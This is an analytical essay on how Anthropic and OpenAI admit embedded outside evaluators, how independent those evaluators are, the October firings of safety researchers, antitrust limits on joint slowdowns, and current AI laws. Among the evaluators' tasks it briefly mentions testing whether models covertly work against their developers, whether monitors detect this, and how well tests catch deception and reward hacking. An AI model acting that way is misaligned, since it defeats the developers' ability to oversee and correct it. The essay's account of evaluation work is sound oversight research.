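In his September essay, Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to pacing. He cited banking, where regulators sometimes place "supervisors" among a bank's employees. A bank can prepare for an annual inspection, but a supervisor who is there all year can see how it makes ordinary decisions.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, while a bank has to accept its regulator. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the labs. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw because of conflicts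 of interest.

The objection about authority is the more serious. Banking is a good precedent for giving outsiders broad access, but bank supervisors also have legal authority, whereas METR has access because Anthropic invited it. METR has some leverage if it can publish, because Anthropic could hardly end the arrangement after a damaging report without people noticing. METR deserves credit for disclosing the social ties, but readers should still take them into account.

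### From the September promises to the November pilot

On September 12, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators stay permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, and publish without its editorial control, Nolan reports. They would also get desks, badges and company laptops, according to Constantin. The same day, Altman called giving evaluators employee-like access a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

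Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on September 18. A few days later OpenAI published its own priorities for outside assessors. The priorities consist of four areas to assess and seven principles, and they include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and was in early discussions with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

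OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced a pilot with four organizations. The table shows what each is to examine.

| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | What a model's internals reveal during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
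| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a separate test of the monitors is planned |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

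Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary, and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. But he concludes that it does not keep Altman's promise. Transluce, one of those partners, effectively confirms this in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, where it describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee.

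Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, wrote on X that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even if that is true, Altman had promised more than access to selected tools.

Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, without mentioning what Altman had said on September 12. In the accord, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which is much easier than treating them like employees.

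### OpenAI's terms compared with Anthropic's

OpenAI's protocol has six parts, beginning with the scope of each assessment. OpenAI gives assessors what it thinks their task requires, which can include source code, training data and monitoring systems. Transluce may ask for more as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

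On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo Research considered its access in the pilot too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said OpenAI saw the task as covering only "one part of one model's training". This is a serious limit because Apollo wants to know whether models try to subvert their developers' control at all, and if it found nothing in that one part, it would learn little about the rest.

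Anthropic lets METR use its internal tools on roughly the same terms as the company's own risk-assessment teams, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site that quotes Anthropic's announcement. METR therefore shouldn't have to negotiate each time it wants to investigate something new.

Under the second part of its protocol, OpenAI provides a secure environment at its offices, with devices and a temporary workspace. There, Transluce's staff can use at least one unreleased OpenAI model and read raw reasoning, many records of earlier training and test runs, and safety case documentation. This is an important gain because outsiders otherwise have no way to check the argument OpenAI makes for a training run.

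Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers this a glaring omission because the messages would show what employees tell one another about a problem.

Some restrictions on access are reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but attackers would have more reason to target an evaluator that held a lab's secrets. Working on the lab's own computers reduces that risk, and Anthropic gives METR's team company laptops and office space.

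The protocol's third part covers oversight and disputes. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first approaches its contact at the company. It can then go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and it can also raise concerns with the committee directly. This process is better than leaving the final decision to the team under assessment, though the committee is still part of OpenAI. At Anthropic, METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

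OpenAI's rules on assessors talking to employees are much stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI approves a list of employees with whom Apollo Research may talk freely. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

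Even after an approved conversation, Apollo cannot publish what an employee said unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against mistakes and gossip, but an employee may hesitate to share something awkward if the company will know who spoke. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

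The next measures are disclosures of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. During a cooling-off period, someone who leaves one organization normally may not take certain work with the other. This prevents an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of soon getting a job there. OpenAI also approves the Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for conflicts and security risks. Security screening makes sense, but OpenAI could also use its approval power to keep out a critic.

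The organizations can have conflicts of interest too. Apollo Research has done joint research with OpenAI, which gives it useful knowledge of the company and a relationship to protect. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's part in the pilot looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Under Anthropic's stated criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

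The last part of the protocol, on publication, gives OpenAI time to respond to problems before an assessor discloses them. This is common in computer security, where publishing an unrepaired weakness would help attackers. OpenAI also receives Transluce's report in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms are similar, but OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable.

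These terms are better than the ones OpenAI published a year earlier. Under the contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors needed written approval before publishing anything, and the output of unreleased models counted as confidential. Transluce now controls the text of its report, apart from the redactions, but it still may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public could therefore learn nothing from Transluce about the models that embedded evaluators are supposed to reach before release, although the Safety and Security Committee will get the full findings.

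InternetUA reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' design.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators have begun to write some standards themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum operating conditions, called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions under which it worked. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such conditions publicly an essential part of the pilot. That right is valuable because readers can discount a reassuring report if they know what the evaluators could not see.

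### How independent are the evaluators?

A reader can judge an evaluator's independence by asking who pays, who picks the topic, who can block publication, and what happens after a bad finding. Both labs fall short on at least one of these.

Anthropic's weakest point is how it pays its evaluator, Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the evaluations directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. With that much business at stake, Accenture has a strong reason to avoid a dispute with Anthropic, and the arrangement fits badly with Anthropic's own criterion of financial independence. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet.

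METR is in a stronger position, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer all its assessors payment that never depended on the results. Under that policy, OpenAI can't withhold payment over an unfavorable result, but an evaluator can still worry about losing the next contract.

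OpenAI keeps more control than Anthropic over what assessors examine. It agreed a specific task with each assessor, and only METR has a clear right to set its own priorities, a right limited to a single training run. At Anthropic, METR's wider access should let it choose where to look, though six people can examine only a small part of what a frontier lab does. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

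Anthropic's publication terms for METR are clearly better than OpenAI's for Transluce, but a lab can keep evidence from the public even without a veto. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, which left readers to trust METR's judgment. They have more reason to trust that than Anthropic's account of itself.

Neither lab gives its evaluators much power after a bad finding. Transluce can take its findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and publish most of them, but it can't stop a training run under its terms. METR has no such authority at Anthropic either, if Gyges is right that Anthropic could revoke any power it granted. The labs could also decline to renew an arrangement. Transluce and OpenAI have not settled the details of the assessment they intend for 2027, so Transluce could lose that work if it annoys OpenAI this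 winter.

A lab could fix part of this without a new law. It could promise in advance that no run will go ahead while a serious finding from an embedded evaluator remains unanswered, and let the evaluator decide whether the answer is adequate. Amodei went further in November and proposed including embedded evaluators in legislation. A legal requirement would at least prevent a lab from dismissing its evaluators.

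### The October dismissals

An embedded evaluator also depends on employees who feel free to talk. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that involved contact with METR. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), The Wall Street Journal first reported the story on October 1, writing that the company accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

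On October 8, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups in which they denied mishandling sensitive information. They wrote that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside evaluators.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

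Korbak said he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the dismissed researchers were involved in that investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

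Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the researchers, that it cited their handling of sensitive information, or that METR was at the company by invitation. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was the real reason OpenAI fired them. Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI did not say publicly what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke. Both accounts could be partly right. Balesni may have removed everything he considered sensitive and still broken a policy, and OpenAI may have enforced a real policy more harshly than usual because it did not welcome the contact.

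OpenAI kept working with METR. The results of METR's three-week attack on the company's monitoring appeared on October 22, and METR joined the November pilot. But employees had seen a colleague say he lost his job over his contact with an evaluator, so they have reason to be careful, whether or not OpenAI was justified. The pilot's list of approved employees could help, since the people on it know they have permission to talk. Everyone else now has a stronger reason to keep quiet, including anyone who has noticed a problem that OpenAI did not think to include in the pilot's scope.

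## Working with rival labs without an antitrust exemption

A lab can admit evaluators or hold back a training run without consulting its competitors, but other parts of Altman's program need their cooperation. In September he wanted labs to share standards on misalignment and monitoring, and by the end of November he and Brockman were proposing capability limits for the whole industry. Altman was right that OpenAI needs no antitrust exemption "to begin", but antitrust law becomes a much bigger obstacle once labs make commitments to one another.

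### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Each of these requires at least two parties, so a company does not break Section 1 by deciding on its own to delay a product. Two competitors that agree to delay their products may well break it.

A court can infer an agreement from messages and behavior, even if nobody signed anything. But in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not merely that rivals acted alike. If one gas station raises its price and the station across the road follows, neither has broken Section 1 unless they arranged it.

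*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge agreements in two main ways. Some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, are illegal "per se", meaning in themselves, so the court doesn't ask whether the companies had a good reason or whether anyone suffered. Courts judge most other agreements, such as two bakeries agreeing to test a new oven together, under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

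Antitrust mistakes are expensive because private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Suppose a court finds that an agreed slowdown reduced the value of 10 million AI subscriptions by $1 a month each for a year. The loss is $120 million, so the damages are $360 million, and each company in the agreement can be liable for the whole amount.

### Why safety is a weak defense

The Supreme Court considered a similar argument about safety in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from bidding against one another on price, so clients had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners on bridges and buildings, endangering the public.

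The Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the society was right about the danger. Under the rule of reason, companies can argue that their agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful, because Congress settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act. The Court added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Each engineer could still refuse to bid, but the engineers could not agree with one another to refuse.

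The labs' case for slowing down together closely resembles the engineers' argument. Amodei warned in September of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives, and a lab that defended a joint slowdown on that ground would be telling the court that competition makes AI dangerous. One of the anonymous antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the 1978 decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* similarly warns that public safety arguments "do not fare well" even under the rule of reason.

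Labs could still defend some safety agreements as good for competition. For example, customers can't easily tell which labs' monitoring works. A common test would let them compare, and the labs might then compete harder on safety. This is a reasonable defense of a shared standard, but it doesn't justify an agreement to slow development.

### Four steps, from the safest to the riskiest

A lab that adopts a safeguard on its own takes almost no risk under Section 1, because it has agreed with nobody. OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's six-week delay both fit this description, provided each company decided independently. A lab may also publish its safeguard and hope that others copy it. The risk begins when a lab makes its restraint conditional on a rival's, because "we will wait if you wait" is an offer the rival can accept.

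Hiring an outside evaluator is nearly as safe. The lab does make an agreement, but an organization like METR doesn't compete with it. However, METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and if rivals pass their plans to each other through a shared go-between, a court can treat that as an agreement between them. METR therefore has to keep each lab's training schedule from the other, and some of the confidentiality rules that frustrate readers of its reports help it do this.

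The next step is for labs to share reports of safety incidents. Courts usually judge agreements to exchange information by their effects, which here would depend on what the reports contain. Suppose a lab tells its rivals that its monitors missed a certain kind of misbehavior, and explains why. The rivals can fix their own monitors and compete as hard as before. If the lab adds that its largest training run is on hold until January, they also learn that they can compete less hard. Incident reports are much easier to defend if they leave out schedules, prices and product plans.

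Some labs already exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but not SpaceXAI or any startups. Even the members are nervous about what they discuss. According to Just Security, the forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that they had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to discussing how to identify distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers) and had not discussed how to counter it. Felstead suggests that similar fears may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic used only publicly released models when they tested each other's systems in 2025.

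A common monitoring standard carries somewhat more risk because the labs are agreeing on how to behave, not just telling one another what happened. Companies often write technical standards together, and courts usually apply the rule of reason to them. A monitoring standard would be easiest to defend if any developer could help write it and nobody had to adopt it. It would also help if the standard set a goal, such as the share of serious violations a monitor must catch in a drill, and let each lab choose its own method.

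Large labs could misuse such a standard to shut out smaller ones. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, which a startup might struggle to pay for. If the big labs wrote a needlessly expensive standard and then persuaded cloud companies to refuse service to anyone who didn't follow it, the startup would have a strong antitrust case. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts pointed to a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

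A standard can also conceal an agreement to slow down. If the labs agree that nobody will start a large run until their monitors catch 95% of serious violations, and they all know this will take six months, they have in effect agreed to wait six months. A court could treat the standard as an agreement to delay.

An open agreement to delay models or cap their capability carries by far the greatest antitrust risk. Felstead considers a plan in which all the labs pause when one of them finds a dangerous capability, and resume once they have adequate safeguards. He thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily see it as a restriction of output, a classic violation of the Sherman Act. A cap would restrict the quality of models rather than the quantity sold, but frontier labs compete mainly on capability.

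The labs' one decent argument would be that courts hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar arrangement as illegal per se, and no court has judged an AI pause. They might therefore get a full hearing under the rule of reason. They would then have to show that slowing down helps competition, which brings them back to the defense that failed for the engineers.

A worthy purpose doesn't change the antitrust analysis much, even when the government would benefit. Just Security gives the example of a recent executive order that asks labs to let the government review new models for 30 days before release. Several labs might be willing to offer more time but fear falling behind if they do it alone. If they all agreed on 90 days, officials would have longer to look for dangers, but competitors would also have agreed to hold back their products for an extra 60 days.

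### The lawsuit over the September posts

The class action *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on September 18, concerns the difference between independent choices and an agreement. The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they don't object to a lab slowing itself down, only to the "shortcut" of labs doing so collectively.

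Stan reports that the plaintiffs rely on public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and say the labs' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also quote Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption as proof of intent. They argue that the labs knew they had a legal problem, because Amodei had asked for a waiver, and that Altman's post shows they went ahead anyway.

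That reading is unfair to Altman, who was writing about work OpenAI could begin without a waiver. The larger claim also has an obvious weakness, because the executives agreed in public that AI should advance more slowly, but none of them promised a rate, a date or a particular model. Musk's whole reply, which Constantin quotes, was "Dario is right." Without specific terms, the agreement would be hard to enforce as a production quota.

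The plaintiffs' better evidence was Chris Lehane's disclosure, the day after Altman's post, that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The companies probably faced little legal risk if they discussed how to monitor models, but they may have exposed themselves to liability if they compared training schedules. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' internal records to find out what they discussed. That possibility gives the labs' lawyers a reason to discourage further meetings, even if the companies would eventually win.

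### Protections short of an exemption

Labs that want to cooperate can use several existing legal tools. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that these tools leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. However, none of them protects a joint slowdown well.

| Tool | What it offers | Main limit | Position in 2026 |
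|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department explains how it views a specific plan | Often takes months, and private plaintiffs can still sue | Available |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason for joint research, and a way to limit damages to actual losses | Excludes agreements to restrict output | In force |
| Standards Development Organization Advancement Act (2004) | Similar protection for bodies that write voluntary standards through an open process | Does not protect the companies that take part | In force |
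| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | An exemption for sharing information about cyber threats and defenses | Congress wrote it for conventional cybersecurity | Long-term renewal stalled as of June |
| Federal guidelines on collaboration among competitors | A description of how the agencies judge joint projects | Did not bind courts | Withdrawn in December 2024 |

A business review letter would suit a monitoring standard, since the labs could wait a few months for an answer before adopting the standard. It would be too slow for an urgent warning about a new way models misbehave. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, can issue similar advisory opinions, but these also tend to be slow.

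The joint research law could help labs that want to develop tests or monitoring tools together. In the earlier example, limiting damages to actual losses would reduce them from $360 million to $120 million. Labs must notify the government to get that protection, but according to Just Security, the process fits badly with fast-moving AI research, where engineers often need to talk before anyone has written a contract. Felstead wants Congress to extend the law to output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk.

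The cybersecurity law is the closest existing model for an AI exemption. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC assured companies in a statement that antitrust law should not prevent them from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained nervous, and Congress passed a statutory exemption the next year. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the exemption already covers certain AI safety research, while Just Security considers it too narrow for the present risks. The law's future is also in doubt. Political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal, according to a June story on the news site ArcaMax.

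New guidance from the two agencies would be the quickest improvement. The agencies have asked for public comment on replacing the guidelines they withdrew, but by late summer they had issued nothing on AI security. Guidance would reassure labs about federal enforcement, but it would not stop a private lawsuit or a claim under state law. The four subscribers could have sued even if the Justice Department had approved of everything the labs discussed.

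### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that labs could hold certain safety discussions. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated these discussions "or at least enable[d]" them, and that officials would not have to take part. A waiver that fully protected the labs would need an act of Congress, because agencies cannot block private lawsuits.

The best argument for an antitrust exemption starts with the labs' fear of falling behind if they slow down alone. Antitrust law allows a lab to delay on its own, though the lab may lose customers without making the world much safer. A joint delay would do more good, but the law probably forbids it.

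OpenAI also raised the antitrust question with Congress in September. This suggests that the company expected to want legal protection later, though it doesn't contradict Altman's post.

The Trump administration was unsympathetic. On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, by October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360 describes the request as one for a broad exemption, much broader than the narrow one in Amodei's essay.

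Ferguson may be more open to guidance. He dissented in 2024 when the FTC voted to withdraw its guidelines on collaboration, as Felstead notes.

David Sacks, the former Trump official who had dared the labs to act, argued that they are free to slow down voluntarily but should get no antitrust waiver. He is right that a lab needs nobody's permission to pause, and his challenge is a good test of whether executives mean what they write. But a lab that refuses to slow down alone isn't necessarily insincere, since it may fear losing the lead to someone less careful. OpenAI and Anthropic have partly met his challenge by delaying work in 2026 without an exemption.

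Some critics who want stricter control of large companies reached the same conclusion about a waiver. In the *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse. They would continue the safety talks but give them a structure until Washington has "real leadership". Structured talks could help labs exchange incident reports or write a monitoring standard, but they would not make it lawful for the labs to agree on a common speed.

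Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, wants Congress to regulate AI instead of relying on the companies. In October she dismissed a self-policing "constitution" that AI leaders had signed, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts also preferred regulation in advance to an antitrust exemption.

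Most experts on that panel opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One worried that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete, or would write them for short-term political reasons. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts, so these are some informed opinions rather than a survey of the profession.

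Whether an exemption is safe depends mostly on its wording, and Congress already had a proposed text when Amodei published his essay. Calling the request a ruse doesn't settle whether an exemption is a good idea. Another company could abuse a waiver that Amodei obtained in good faith, and an exemption could be useful even if every lab asking for it had selfish reasons.

### The Banks-Schiff bill

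On July 23, Senators Adam Schiff (D) and Jim Banks (R) introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (2026). Representatives Bob Latta (R) and George Whitesides (D) led it in the House. The sponsors presented it chiefly as a defense against Chinese companies that copy American models through distillation. A one-page summary from Schiff's office (2026) cites Anthropic's discovery of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

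The bill would create two antitrust exemptions, one for sharing information or assistance about AI security risks and another for agreements that reduce those risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting" AI, so it would do much more than help labs catch copyists. The official announcement (2026) mentions limits on deploying high-risk models. The bill's text also covers limits on developing and training them, so it could protect much of the pacing that Amodei wants.

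An agreement would have to address at least one of six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over it
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system
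- AI that improves itself, or helps other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms
- weak protection against unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

Before delaying or limiting anything together, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval. This procedure would work well for a one-month delay after a lab discovered a dangerous capability. It would work less well for a permanent cap on capability, because the labs would have to connect the cap to a specific risk.

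If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did had any other purpose. That could be difficult, because a delay might make AI safer but also give a struggling lab time to catch up, and the lab's emails might show that its executives knew this. The exemption would therefore give companies a defense in court but wouldn't prevent lawsuits. The attorney general could also ask a judge to stop an agreement made in good faith if it was likely to increase the overall risk, perhaps by giving a reckless foreign developer time to catch up.

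The bill expressly rules out price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts for companies that share information, but doesn't repeat this for companies that agree on delays. Those agreements must be solely for safety, which would still exclude ordinary price-fixing. It's less clear what would happen if several labs punished a rival for refusing to join their pause.

The bill also sets no time limit on joint delays and would exempt the written notice from public disclosure, so customers might not know that the labs had agreed to slow down. Such secrecy is an odd way to build the public confidence Altman wants, although it would make sense for details that could help an attacker. Just Security's writers, who contributed to the bill through the Law Reform Institute and support it, think its safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. That seems right for sharing information but optimistic for joint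 delays. Felstead's proposal is better on this point because it would allow safety-related limits on output only under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

A similar proposal that Latta submitted to the House Rules Committee in June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have given the government more control. Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well as the attorney general, and would have lost the exemption if either determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. Under the July bill, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge before a company lost the exemption.

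The bill has support from both parties, and its endorsers include Google and several AI safety groups. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list that Schiff's office published. In July the Senate referred the bill, S. 5105, to its Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Congressional Activities*, 2026). Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill at one point in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). In mid-November, antitrust experts were still debating whether Congress should create an exemption.

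### European law

An American exemption would not protect the labs in Europe, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it can apply to companies based elsewhere if their agreement affects the European market. It allows agreements that promote technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and substantial competition remains.

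The European Commission stopped approving individual agreements in 2004, as Constantin notes, so companies have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but that guidance does not bind courts. Its guidelines are fairly permissive about technical standards that any company can help write and none has to follow, which would help the labs defend a monitoring standard. A joint slowdown would be much harder to defend, because the labs would have to show that consumers benefit from it and that nothing less restrictive would work.

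### What OpenAI can begin without permission

Most of what Altman described on September 14 is safe under antitrust law if OpenAI does it alone. OpenAI can write safety cases, monitor its models, bring in auditors and slow its own training. It can also publish its methods for other labs to adapt, and tell the public what would make it stop, as long as it isn't using the announcement to bargain with its rivals.

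Labs need to take more care with the shared standards on misalignment and monitoring, but they don't need an exemption. OpenAI would be wise to develop the standards through an open body, let each lab decide whether to adopt them, and keep training schedules out of the discussion. If a standard is likely to delay models, OpenAI could first ask the Justice Department for a business review letter.

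OpenAI cannot safely agree with Anthropic or Google on how fast to improve their models, or on the industry-wide capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November. Pachocki's version, in which each lab adopts the common limit on its own, is safer if the labs decide independently. If executives agree on the limit in a private meeting, announcing it separately won't protect them much.

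Without an exemption, the labs can still lawfully seek a common speed limit by lobbying for one. Under Supreme Court decisions from the 1960s, competitors can generally lobby the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition among them. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore ask Congress to slow them both down. If Congress requires every lab to wait 60 days, each can obey without an agreement with the others.

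## Finding out what laws already require and what new ones would add

A law that slowed every lab at once would avoid the antitrust problem, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. Altman was writing about federal legislation when he said OpenAI did not need to wait. California and the European Union already regulate frontier labs, including OpenAI, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027.

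### The laws in force or about to start

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The companies must also publish a report on each new frontier model they release, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents.

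SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. This turns some of a lab's promises into legal duties. If a lab's framework said that it would test every model's hacking ability before staff used the model widely, and the lab skipped a test, California could take it to court. But the lab still decides what to promise, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. It can also legally weaken an existing promise, though it must publish any material change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

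New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but allows less time to report an incident and permits larger fines for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the labs.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill shortly before a federal draft appeared in June. OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 315 as well as the California and New York laws. Lehane wants other states to adopt the safeguards these laws share until they amount to a national baseline, which Congress could then write into federal law. He calls this "reverse federalism".

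The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it is based. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

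A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes in detail how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

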